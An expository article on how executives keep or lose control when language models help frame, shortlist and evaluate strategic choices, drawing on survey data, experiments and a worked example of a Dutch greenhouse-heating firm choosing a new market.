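# Human agency in AI-assisted organisational decisions

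## How organisations make strategic choices and where AI comes in

Organisations now often consult artificial intelligence before they make important choices. An executive might ask a language model (an AI system trained on text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini) to summarise a market, list companies to buy or look for holes in a plan. The executive still makes the decision and is accountable for the result, but advice can shape a choice well before anyone makes it. Whoever words the question or draws up the shortlist has already ruled out some answers. Human agency in AI-assisted decisions is how much control the responsible people keep when a machine does part of this work.

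The problem of human agency predates AI, since managers have always relied on staff, consultants and habit. Researchers described how organisations decide decades before chatbots arrived, and their account is useful here because it breaks a decision into parts, some of which a tool can affect much more than others.

### The steps of a strategic decision

A strategic decision is a choice that commits substantial resources, sets long-term direction and gets slow, noisy feedback. Examples include entering a foreign market, buying a rival and closing a division. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that such choices are also ambiguous and have many interacting parts. They can be too complex for a manager to think through. A shopkeeper who prices milk too high finds out within a week, but a manufacturer that enters the wrong country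 may need five years to find out. By then the exchange rate, the competitors and half the management have changed, so nobody can say with much confidence what went wrong. As a result, managers can go on trusting bad strategic advice for years.

A strategic decision has six steps. *Framing* defines the problem, including its goal, its boundaries and what counts as a relevant option. *Generating* produces the option set, the alternatives available at the moment of choice. *Evaluating* means estimating what each alternative would cost and bring in, and *choosing* means settling on one. *Committing* turns the choice into contracts, hires and public announcements. *Reviewing* compares the outcome with what people expected, and may lead them to adjust or withdraw. Real decisions don't always follow this order. Evaluation can reveal that the framing was wrong, and some firms commit before they evaluate.

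In the textbook account of rational choice, a decision-maker lists every alternative, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. The social scientist Herbert Simon argued from the 1940s onwards that nobody can do this, because people have limited knowledge, attention and power to calculate. They intend to choose rationally but can do so only within these limits, a condition Simon called bounded rationality. As a result, managers typically "satisfice", which means they set a standard that an option must meet, look at options one after another and take the first that meets it.

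A satisficing manager considers options in an order x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, estimates the value v(xᵢ) of each, and picks the first for which v(xᵢ) ≥ a, where the threshold a is the manager's aspiration level. The order would not affect the choice of someone who could compare every option, but it can affect a satisficer's choice, as can errors in the estimates and the height of the threshold. An adviser who changes the order, the estimates or the threshold can therefore change the choice even if the facts stay the same.

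Strategy researchers also divide the mental work into representation, search and aggregation, and Csaszar and colleagues use this division to analyse what AI might change. A representation is the simplified picture of the business that managers reason with, including which customers matter, who competes and what drives cost. Search means looking for courses of action within that picture. Aggregation combines several people's opinions into one decision, whether by vote, by consensus or by the chief executive's choice. Representation matters most during framing, but it also shapes evaluation, since managers can only estimate effects that their picture contains. Search produces the options, and aggregation happens when people compare their evaluations and choose. The scheme mostly leaves out committing and reviewing, even though these steps determine whether an organisation can later change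 a decision.

### What it takes to be in charge

Human agency in an organisational decision is the power of the people responsible for it to set the question, accept or reject options for their own reasons, and undo the choice.

A board that debates whether to expand at all is setting its own question. A board that receives a paper headed "Which country next?" and never queries the heading has let somebody else set it. Having one's own reasons doesn't require inventing them. A director can learn a reason from an adviser, but must understand it well enough to say what would count against it. And undoing a choice means returning to something like the old position at a bearable cost. A five-year lease with a break clause leaves that power partly intact, and the sale of the only factory does not. (Economists put a price on being able to wait and choose after learning more, and call it option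 value.)

A signature on the final document is the usual proof that a human decided, but it is weak evidence. Each of the three powers can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and the document could carry the same signature in all of them. The chief executive may have spent a month on the question or may have opened the file that morning. The signature does establish who had formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and who will take the blame. But real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, may lie with whoever supplied the information.

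An executive who signs what a consultant wrote may lack all three powers even when no AI is involved. The fair comparison for a firm that uses AI is therefore the same firm relying on its analysts, consultants and habits. Hardly any firm has ever had an ideal executive who thinks everything through alone, so that is the wrong benchmark.

### Deciding with AI and deciding about AI

People who write about AI in management often fail to distinguish AI-assisted decisions from adoption decisions. An AI-assisted decision can be on any subject, as long as people consult an AI system before choosing. An adoption decision is about whether, where and how fast to use AI, and people can make it with or without AI advice.

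Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a research brief on how top executives decide, includes examples of both AI-assisted and adoption decisions. An Austrian board chair used a language model for scenario planning before a strategic investment. This was an AI-assisted decision because its subject was the investment. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investment committee. This was an adoption decision because its subject was AI itself. Each deal the committee has since considered alongside Ada's analysis is an AI-assisted decision. Ada's assessments reportedly match the team's 80–90% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the team may have moved towards Ada's assessment, or both may have reached the obvious answer separately.

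Evidence about decisions made with AI advice doesn't apply to decisions about adopting AI without further argument, or vice versa. If AI advice improved managers' forecasts, it would not follow that a company should use AI in its customer service. And a company that rushed into an AI contract may not have consulted AI about it, so its haste may not be evidence of how AI advice affects decisions.

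### One firm and one new market

A hypothetical Dutch maker of greenhouse heating equipment has flat sales at home. The chief executive asks the management committee which country to enter next. This framing already leaves out new products, service contracts and staying put. Three candidates come up because the head of sales met some Polish growers at a trade fair, the finance director once worked in Canada, and a distributor in Morocco keeps calling. The committee wants a return of at least 12% within four years. An analyst starts with Poland, where the data are easiest to find, and after six weeks estimates a return of 13%. The finance director makes a half-hearted case for Canada. Nobody finishes the work on Morocco, which would have returned 17%. The committee picks Poland, leases a warehouse, hires forty people and agrees to review the results in two years.

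This is a fairly ordinary case of satisficing. The order of the options determined the outcome, and that order resulted from a trade fair and the state of Polish statistics.

Now suppose that the same firm uses a language model throughout. The table marks the points at which the tool could change the result.

| Step | What the firm does with the tool | What the tool can change |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The chief executive describes the flat sales and asks for a draft agenda item | The goal and the boundaries: "which country?" or "should we expand at all?" |
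| Generating | The analyst asks for ten candidate countries, best first | Which countries appear, in what order, and which never appear |
| Evaluating | The analyst asks for market summaries, scores and a stress test | The criteria, the estimates, the labels ("moderate risk") and how certain it all sounds |
| Choosing | An assistant feeds in the directors' comments and asks for one page with a recommendation | Which disagreements survive the summary, and which option starts the meeting as favourite |
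| Committing | The project team asks for a launch plan | The size and speed of the first investment, and so the cost of pulling out |
| Reviewing | The tool tracks sales and flags deviations | What counts as a deviation, and when anyone looks |

This kind of influence can help the firm. If the model lists Morocco first, the committee studies Morocco first, sees a 17% return and stops looking, and the firm does better than it did with the trade fair. But the model may have little information about Moroccan greenhouses and estimate the return at 10%. Morocco then fails the test and is dropped before anyone with local knowledge has looked at it. In either case, the committee may not know why the list looked as it did.

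Csaszar and colleagues are more hopeful and think AI could loosen the limits Simon described. If an analysis takes minutes instead of six weeks, the firm can study Poland, Canada, Morocco and thirty other countries before it picks one. In one demonstration with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, they described a business school that planned to spend a billion-dollar gift on repositioning itself around technology and entrepreneurship, and asked the model to criticise the plan. It produced 15 objections, including that a curriculum built on current trends could soon be out of date. They note that a human devil's advocate needs days of skilled work and may hesitate to contradict the chief executive. In another demonstration, they asked for an analysis of competition in the business-school industry, and the model graded each competitive force "Low", "Moderate" or "High". These examples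 show how little time and effort such analyses now take, but the researchers judged the results reasonable by eye, with no comparison group. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

Attention is still limited when analysis becomes easier to produce. A committee with thirty-three country reports will read only a few, and those few have to be chosen. If the tool ranks the reports, the bottleneck has moved from producing analysis to selecting it. The grades raise a similar difficulty. "Moderate" looks like a finding, but it is a judgement about how much a force matters to this firm.

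The Capgemini Research Institute's brief presents its own version of the new-market example in seven stages. The executive poses the question. AI then retrieves past cases, brings together colleagues' views and points out blind spots, stress-tests the possible paths and suggests the "most viable options". The executive makes the final decision, a phased launch aimed at a fast-growing customer segment, and AI refines the plan and monitors progress. Capgemini stresses that executives make the final decision and remain accountable for it. The diagram shows this, but AI has already helped to narrow the options by then. Only the opening question is the executive's alone, and elsewhere in the brief Capgemini recommends AI for helping leadership teams "define what to discuss and why". The early steps matter more than the diagram suggests because later steps cannot easily correct their mistakes.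 For example, a country left off the list of options will not be scored, debated or voted on.

### How much executives use AI

The most careful count of executives' AI use comes from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). Working with teams at central banks and a university, they surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They used stratified samples, drawing firms from separate groups so that the whole would resemble the economy better than a list of volunteers does. More than two thirds of the executives used AI in a typical working week, and their use averaged 1.5 hours.

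Use varied widely among the executives. According to Fortune (2026), nearly 70% used AI for less than an hour a week, including 28% who never used it; 24% used it for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. The typical executive therefore falls well below the average, which a small group of heavy users pulls up. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a parallel survey of about 3,000 American workers, who averaged about 1.8 hours, not much more than the executives.

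Yotzov and colleagues also asked about firms as a whole and found that 69% used AI. More than 90% of executives saw no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on productivity. These figures describe what followed from decisions to adopt AI. They do not measure whether AI has made anyone's strategic choices better or worse. An executive can decide whether a firm adopts AI without using it in their own work. Charter, an American workplace research and media company, noted in a column on the same data that leaders who do not use the tools themselves are still deciding on AI investment and workforce plans.

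In August 2026, Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work and whose companies had at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8% of the 1,547 managers and 16.3% of the 2,952 individual contributors (staff who manage nobody). If the sample were random, the executives' figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the survey gives no reason to think that executives and managers differ. The gap between both groups and individual contributors is much too large to be due to chance.

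Charter's figure of a third covers only executives who use AI. If about a quarter of executives use none, as Yotzov and colleagues found in the four countries they studied, the figure would correspond to about a quarter of all executives. This estimate is rough because the two samples cover different firms at different times. Trusting AI over personal judgement is also not always a mistake. A chief executive who does so on the tax treatment of a lease may be right, and the percentage doesn't separate that case from the choice of a new market.

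Capgemini, a consulting and technology company that sells AI services, asked more directly about strategy. In August and September 2025, its research institute surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, at organisations with revenue above $10 billion. It published the results in January 2026. Of the 500, 17% said they actively used AI in strategic decisions, which Capgemini defined as using it at several stages as standard practice. Another 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, and 31% were experimenting. Use in group meetings was less common, with 7% using AI actively in all of them and 23% in certain ones. Most of the reported use was routine, such as research, analysis and summaries. Because the survey covered only very large firms, its sample does not represent business in general.

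In the same survey, executives reported what they do when AI contradicts them. Just 1% said they follow the AI's recommendation, and 16% said they override it. Another 27% take the disagreement to their team. The largest group, 39%, explain their reasoning to the AI and try to work out a better answer with it, and a further 17% have it run the analysis again. So more than half respond by consulting the AI again. Capgemini counts this as collaboration, and it may well be, but it also gives the AI more chances to affect the answer than any other response does.

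### What self-reports cannot show

The gap between 1% and 32.8% comes partly from the questions. Charter asked about trust in general, while Capgemini asked what executives do in an open conflict with AI, when it is unflattering to admit to following the machine. Wording and sample can change the answer greatly. In a survey of 200 British business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, reported by the news site Futurism, 62% said that they used AI to make "most decisions", which is hard to reconcile with a typical use of under an hour a week. Yotzov and colleagues note that even on the simpler question of how many firms use AI, published estimates differ more than tenfold.

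What people say about trust also differs from what they do with advice. Peck notes that the Charter figures cover only stated trust, and that nobody checked whether the executives follow AI on consequential decisions. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that in the same survey, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, against 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, suggests that executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake, which is plausible but a guess. The two findings at least suggest that checking an answer and acting on the check are separate habits.

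Surveys miss some AI use. *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 36% of AI users in Charter's study had hidden their use from a manager, colleague or client. Executives may also be exposed to AI without using it themselves, because other people write most of what they read. Richard Goff, chief procurement officer at the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, told Capgemini that AI there was something "we use individually or through our support teams" and was good for preparing committee papers. An executive can truthfully report no AI use after reading a paper that a model largely wrote. Hours of personal use may therefore understate AI's influence on a decision by an unknown amount.

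Measuring AI use in hours also treats every kind of use alike. Ten minutes spent wording the question for a board meeting could matter more than a whole morning of tidying up emails. Records of actual use avoid the problem of faulty memory, but they still don't show how much each use mattered. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant and classified 49% of them as support for cognitive work, such as analysing information, solving problems and evaluating. Microsoft sells Copilot, but the bigger problem is that the logs cover only the conversations, and the decisions are made elsewhere.

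Executives' opinions of the results are weaker evidence still. In Capgemini's survey, 47% reported noticeable or greater gains in the quality of their decisions, fewer than the 59% who reported savings in time and cost. People can observe time saved, but to know that a strategic decision was better, they would need to know how the alternative would have turned out, and they would usually have to wait several years. Questionnaires also cannot detect when a tool leads executives to miss an option, because executives cannot report an option they never saw. Detecting this requires giving the same case to similar managers, some with the tool and some without it, and comparing the options they propose.

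## Who frames the problem

A language model can end up defining a problem without being asked to. Managers' requests often leave out the goal, the boundaries or both, so the model has to make assumptions about them to write an analysis. Those assumptions then define the problem unless someone questions them.

Older business software seldom had this effect. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares traditional decision support systems to sophisticated calculators, which processed structured data using rules people had set in advance and handled vague strategic problems poorly. A manager who wanted a forecast had to specify what to forecast, whereas a language model will give a long, confident answer to a vague request.

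### From a loose request to a short agenda

Suppose the chief executive of the Dutch greenhouse-heating firm types: "Our sales in the Netherlands are flat. Please analyse our options for growth." The model first defines the problem as a saturated home market and concludes that the company should expand abroad. This is a reasonable reading of very little information, but sales could also be flat because growers are putting off purchases while gas prices are uncertain, or because they are leaving for a competitor whose boilers are easier to repair. The model then compares ten countries and recommends a closer look at Poland, Canada and Morocco.

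An assistant turns the reply into a committee paper. He or she makes the three countries the agenda and puts the sentence about the saturated market under "Background", which directors tend to skim because it doesn't require them to do anything. The committee spends two hours on the countries. It questions the figures, rejects the model's recommendation and chooses Morocco. The minutes accurately record a lively debate followed by a human decision, but the committee never discussed repairs, and no one had decided to leave them out.

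The assistant summarised faithfully, and the directors were sceptical of everything they saw as open to debate, so it would be hard to accuse anyone involved of trusting the machine too much. The directors could still accept or reject options for their own reasons, but they no longer decided what question they were answering.

Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, innovation and strategy director at the agency group Serviceplan, describes a similar sequence in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026). A strategy team uses AI to study a new market and has a few promising directions within minutes. The leaders then evaluate those directions and no longer ask what the opportunity is. Dobra-Kiel calls this frame compression. Firms used to develop a frame through rounds of discussion and analysis, and AI shortens that process to minutes. People may then remain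 "in the approval loop while quietly disappearing from the framing loop".

AI can produce a coherent framing of a problem with very little effort, but criticising one takes as much effort as before. Once a group has a plausible frame, a colleague who proposes another seems to be delaying the decision. When people spent weeks arguing over a frame, they also tested it as they built it. A firm that gets its frame from AI in minutes has to schedule that testing separately, and may fail to do so.

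Dobra-Kiel also argues that better prompting doesn't fundamentally solve the problem, since a prompt refines the search within a frame and rarely questions the frame. That seems to understate what prompts can do, since anyone can ask a model for five explanations of flat sales that have nothing to do with foreign markets. She is more convincing on incentives, arguing that even if models become good at proposing different frames, organisations may still take the first plausible one because it is quicker.

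The essay makes an argument but doesn't measure framing. Its main statistic, that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, shows adoption but not how many of those organisations let AI define their strategic problems. Dobra-Kiel also worries that firms using the same models will come to share the same frames. Testing that would require separate evidence about what the models tend to recommend.

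### Power over the agenda

Political scientists had a version of this argument more than sixty years ago. Sociologists who studied American communities kept finding that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists kept finding that many people shared it. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected to looking for power only in visible decisions, because someone who can stop an issue from coming up doesn't have to win a vote on it. They argued that people have power to the extent that they create or reinforce barriers to airing a conflict in public, consciously or not.

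In *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner traces the same idea to E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1960 that no political conflict is more basic than the one over which issues get contested. In a company, that conflict is often over the wording of an agenda item.

A firm could overrule its AI every week and still discuss only what the AI proposed, so override rates are an incomplete measure of human control over AI-assisted decisions. The 16% of executives who told Capgemini that they override AI were describing open disagreements with its answers. The greenhouse committee would count among them because it rejected the model's first choice, but it kept the model's framing of the problem.

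A model has no stake in whether the firm goes to Poland, so it may seem odd to speak of power here. *Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) raised a related difficulty with the original theory, objecting that it confused covert control with biases built into how a community works and had never become a useful analytic tool. The distinction is helpful for AI. A division head who words the prompt so that closing the division never comes up is using covert control, and the firm can deal with it by letting someone else write the prompt. But the model might turn any question about flat sales into a list of countries, because so much business writing treats expansion as the answer. That bias would remain whoever wrote the prompt, and nobody would be exercising control.

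### Why the source of the frame might matter

Mari Sako, a management scholar at the University of Oxford, regards formulating a problem as a quintessentially human activity. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), a published debate among eight researchers, Sako compares strategists with doctors and lawyers, who diagnose a problem, reason about it and act on it. Before doing any of this, a strategist has to work out what the problem is and what the firm wants to achieve. Professional judgement includes this step, whereas an exam supplies the problem and tests whether the candidate can find the right answer. Sako's view is a reason to doubt that a good frame from a machine would serve firms as well as the frames they regularly take from consultants.

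Sako's argument also has a commercial side. Two firms with the same market data may do best to focus on different problems, because they have different histories, skills and ambitions. Access to a model brings no lasting advantage when every competitor can buy it, but framing the problem in a way that fits the particular firm might.

This is also Sako's criticism of dividing strategy into representation, search and aggregation, as Csaszar favours. AI may search faster and combine more opinions, but somebody has to say which problem the search is for. Sako considers the reply that people often discover their problem while searching, in which case AI could suggest problems along with solutions. Sako answers that humans would still have to choose among the suggestions, and that different firms would choose differently.

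Under that answer, people choose from a list of problems that AI has drawn up. This is still the choosing from a menu that Dobra-Kiel warns about, only one level higher. It protects the firm if the people choosing can add a problem of their own and know enough to do so.

Sako also argues that strategy is hard for AI to learn because no simple rule connects an action with its outcome, and too much depends on context. The same things make strategy hard for people to learn. Karim Lakhani of Harvard points out in the same debate that executives rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. The greenhouse committee's unaided frame, "Which country next?", came from a chief executive who had consulted nobody. Sako therefore gives a firm a better reason to care about formulating its own problems than to think its executives will do it well.

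### The arithmetic of a shortlist

Once a frame is in place, a shortlist narrows the choice further, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the firm has ten possible moves and, given unlimited time, would rank them from 1 to 10 by its own criteria. A tool passes three to the committee, which always picks the best of the three.

If the tool's selection of three moves from ten is unrelated to the firm's criteria, the list includes the firm's best move 30% of the time. The best move on the list has an average rank of (10 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 2.75 among the ten. When the ten moves are ranked from best to worst, the three selected moves divide the other seven into four groups: one ahead of the first selected move, one behind the last, and two in between. Random selection makes these groups equal in size on average, so an average of 7/4 = 1.75 moves rank ahead of the best one on the list.

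A real tool should do better, because some of its criteria match the firm's. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies shortlists with the Mallows model, a standard description of a ranking that follows the true order with random errors. A number, here called q, sets the size of the errors, from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one. The tool puts two neighbouring moves in the same order as the firm with probability 1/(1 + q). The best of ten moves reaches a shortlist of three with probability (1 − q³)/(1 − q¹⁰), which falls to 30% as q approaches 1.

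| How often the tool orders two neighbouring moves as the firm would | q | Chance that the firm's best move is on the list | Average rank of the best move on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated criteria) | 1 | 30% | 2.75 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 72% | 1.39 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 88% | 1.14 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 98% | 1.02 |

The improvement is steep because neighbours are the hardest pairs to separate. If a tool's criteria agree only modestly with the firm's, so that it gets just 60% of neighbouring pairs right, it will still place the firm's best move above its worst about 94% of the time.

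But these figures assume random errors, and a tool's errors may all be biased in the same direction. If it favours countries with plenty of published data and the firm's best prospects have little, the best move could make the list less than 30% of the time. The calculation also assumes that somebody has already defined the ten moves. If all ten are countries and the firm's best move is to fix its repair service, the tool cannot find it, however well it ranks countries.

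Donahue and colleagues examine what happens when both the tool and the committee make mistakes. If each orders two neighbouring moves correctly two times in three, either alone would pick the best of ten about 50% of the time. If the tool passes on its top two and the committee judges them independently, the model gives a success rate of 56%, because each side catches some of the other's errors. But if the committee takes the tool's ranking as the truth and departs from it only by accident, the rate drops to 42%, which is worse than letting the tool decide. Donahue and colleagues prove more generally that a shortlist of two helps when the two sides are equally accurate and independent, and that the combination always does worse than the tool alone when the committee is fully anchored on the tool's ranking.

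*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports the hopeful half of this result. In it, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn, an AI system chose which burning tiles a player could put out, and the player could not overrule it. When the set of options was the best size, players scored about 30% higher than people who could pick any burning tile. They also scored about 2% higher than the AI playing alone, which itself did much better than unaided people.

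Straitouri and colleagues could find the best size for the set of options because they had 16,000 games, each of which ended with a score. They tested settings ranging from one where the AI in effect decided to one where every option stayed open, and the best was fairly close to the first. A firm that enters Morocco gets one result after several years, so it has no comparable way to find out whether its shortlists should contain three options or eight.

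### Order, summaries and the pull of the middle

Whether a shortlist helps depends partly on how independently people judge it. Several experiments bear on this, most directly *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study (its hypotheses were published in advance). The researchers showed 278 Americans four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked them to imagine buying each for a friend. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. The researchers had edited the summaries to create a favourable and an unfavourable version for each product. After every stage, participants rated the product and their willingness to buy it on five-point scales.

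An AI summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.39 points when it came after the reviews and about 0.89 points when it came first. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either position. In the analysis that pooled both sources, putting the summary first increased the average shift by 0.250 points for attitude and 0.221 for willingness to buy. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

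Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had influenced them more in 27–28%. An executive who sincerely says they discounted the AI's overview could be making the same mistake.

These results are somewhat reassuring for a committee that reads the underlying evidence after the summary, since the reviews could still change people's minds. But the participants had to read the reviews. Directors can skip the distributor's letter and the repair statistics, and they have a reason to skip them when the summary is good.

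A larger experiment found that placement matters less. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about disputed health topics. Compared with a page that had no AI summary, a page with one shifted attitudes towards the summary's stance. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a small further effect on attitudes, explaining about 0.4% of the variation, and no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. One plausible reason for the difference between the studies is that Xu and colleagues put everything on a single page, where readers could look around, while Wang and colleagues controlled what people saw and when. A committee paper that opens with an AI summary probably falls between these two designs.

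What a list contains may matter as well as its order. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, asked 50 people to choose their favourite poster from sets of eight. Some sets ranged from very sparse to very busy designs, and others contained only similar ones. People picked one of two designated middle designs 56% of the time in the varied sets and 34% in the similar sets, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

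The gap between 56% and 34% is less informative than it looks, because the similar sets contained extra copies of the middle style that did not count as middle choices and may have drawn votes away from the two that did. The comparison of 56% with 25% is sounder, and it fits the well-known compromise effect, in which people avoid the extremes of a range. If that carries over to business plans, a tool that offers a cautious, a balanced and an aggressive version of the Moroccan launch steers the choice towards the balanced one. Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control their variety, so nobody in the study chose among AI outputs, despite the paper's title.

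People tend to stay within a shortlist once they have one. *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance* (2015) reports an experiment with a recommender system in which the final choice came from the shortlist in 215 of the 224 sessions where people used one. But those people had built their lists themselves, from things they already liked. Executives who receive a list from a tool might be more willing to look beyond it, or they might not know what other options exist.

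### How the human's wording frames the model's answer

The way people word a problem can also influence a model's answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a voting problem in two wordings. Each voter chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive regardless, and those who choose B die unless B gets enough votes. One wording stresses the individual and states outright that anyone who chooses A will survive. The other stresses the group and states that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. Each model answered each wording 20 times, for 3,280 answers in total.

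The models chose B, which the researchers treat as the cooperative option, 68.8% of the time with the group wording and 4.3% of the time with the individual wording. The size of the drop varied widely between model families. The Mistral models went from 100% to zero, while the DeepSeek models went only from 35% to 25%.

The two wordings have the same logic except in an exact tie, but the group wording makes it harder to see because the reader has to work out that A is always safe. The models also had to reply with a single letter and no visible reasoning, whereas a model writing a long analysis of a business problem has more opportunity to notice what a question leaves out. The experiment therefore shows that wording can make an enormous difference when models answer briefly, but not how much it matters in a long consultation about strategy.

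Even a much smaller effect would make it harder to say whether the person or the model framed the problem. A chief executive who asks about "options for growth" has already suggested an answer, and the model may repeat that suggestion with market data added. The executive may then mistake the response for independent support. The frame came from the executive, but nobody chose it deliberately, and it now has more authority than it had in the original prompt.

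### Asking for a wider frame

The same sensitivity to wording lets a model widen a frame when asked. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, notes that language models can point out gaps in a vague problem definition, which helps strategists articulate their goals. Csaszar goes much further, imagining systems in which one AI agent proposes a plan, another attacks it, and others play competitors and customers, while a large-scale search finds combinations of business model and market that human teams overlook. He presents that last benefit as a proposition to test.

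The greenhouse firm might give the repair problem a fair chance of reaching the committee by adding one line to the prompt: "Give five different explanations for our flat sales, and say what evidence would tell them apart." This would be a clear gain in human agency over the firm's usual method, because the directors would have more questions to choose from and better grounds for choosing.

Hullman also reports that language models can be surprisingly poor at noticing missing information, which seriously limits their use for finding what a frame leaves out. In the same debate, the sociologist James Evans argues that the design of commercial systems works against variety, because they consider several perspectives internally, select one and present it as a polished recommendation. Evans thinks this effectively replaces the user. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, people who received a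 single credible answer felt confident but were bad at telling true information from false. People did better when two AI systems argued in front of them, one leaning towards their initial view and one against it. The task was judging facts, so the result is only suggestive for strategy, where the competing frames might all be defensible.

Whether people consider a wider frame therefore depends largely on habit. Requesting one takes a sentence, but thinking it through takes perhaps an afternoon, and frame compression tempts people to skip that work. Writing down the problem before consulting AI is one possible safeguard.

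### Evidence from working organisations

None of these experiments involved executives making strategic decisions. The participants judged consumer products, read about health, picked posters or responded to imaginary fires, and the 82 models voted on a fictional catastrophe. The studies make it plausible that order, wording and narrowing affect strategic choices, but they cannot show how large the effects would be among people who know their industry, argue with one another and have weeks to decide.

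No field study appears to record who framed real strategic decisions made with AI. The closest is by the management researcher Natalia Vuori, who studied how board members responded to generative AI. According to Aalto University's *The Role of AI in Revolutionizing Strategy Formulation and Execution*, Vuori studied seven management boards in three industrial companies, conducted 78 interviews and observed 18 strategy meetings. Another Aalto summary, *Generative AI in Strategy Work and Firm Performance*, reports that shared enthusiasm for AI could encourage collaborative strategy work and better performance, while shared hostility led to discord. These findings concern a board's willingness to use AI and don't trace where the definition of any particular problem came from.

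Two studies cited in the debate come closer to measuring how AI affects the range of options. Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, describes research by Bonelli (2025) on venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics. They put more money into companies resembling past successes than non-adopters did, and were less likely to back the unusual ventures that occasionally succeed on a huge scale. Evans reports that scientists who adopt AI tools receive more citations but ask a narrower range of questions, concentrated in established, data-rich fields.

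Both studies concern real choices that had consequences, and both point towards narrowing. But people who adopt AI tools may differ from those who don't, and the investors were using predictive software, which doesn't write problem definitions. Narrowing is also not always a loss, as Bonelli's investors became better at predicting the outcomes that followed historical patterns.

Research on how firms interpret results is also limited. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports no known direct evidence on whether AI summaries of market feedback after a product launch strengthen or weaken confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. AI could weaken the bias because it has no pride invested in the earlier decision, but it could also strengthen it because its fluent summaries are easy to quote selectively.

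Researchers can observe framing inside companies, though it takes patience. *Framing strategy under high complexity*, an ethnographic study of a global manufacturer's digital transformation, followed strategists as they repeatedly reframed their strategy for changing groups of stakeholders. AI could make this research easier. When Bachrach and Baratz wrote, an issue that somebody kept off the agenda often left no trace. A firm that saves its conversations with a language model has a record of the first request, the model's first definition of the problem and every draft up to the paper that reached the board. Comparing those documents would show when the repair problem disappeared, or that nobody had raised it.

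## What language models recommend on strategy

The quality of a model's advice partly determines how much it matters that the model drew up the agenda. Real strategic decisions take years to prove right or wrong, so researchers have judged the advice mainly by using investors' opinions and simulated companies instead.

### Business plans by GPT-3.5

Csaszar and colleagues ran an early test with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of each plan. They corrected the spelling and grammar of the originals so that careless writing would not count against them. 250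 people with investment experience each rated one version of every plan, without knowing who or what had written it.

The raters scored the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the originals and were five percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage came from the rejected plans, which the model's versions outscored by 0.29 standard deviations. The model's versions did no better or worse than the accepted plans.

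In a second study, a language model scored 138 plans from a business-school competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with those of the investors who had judged the plans, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the investors' scores. The correlation was highest for financials (0.57) and lowest for how innovative the idea was (0.21).

Both studies measure what investors like on paper, and neither tracked which businesses made money. The entrepreneurs had also supplied the problem, which Sako considers the most important part of strategy. Like the GPT-4 demonstrations, the results are now mainly of historical interest.

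### Running a battery company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models run a fictional battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. The game, Back Bay Battery, is a common exercise in business schools. The company starts with about 80% of its revenue from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two technologies.

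Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries, and good management can only limit the decline. Supercapacitors pay off only after several years of focused investment, but a player who invests too much too early runs out of cash. The game ends early for players who make very bad forecasts or lose money three years in a row.

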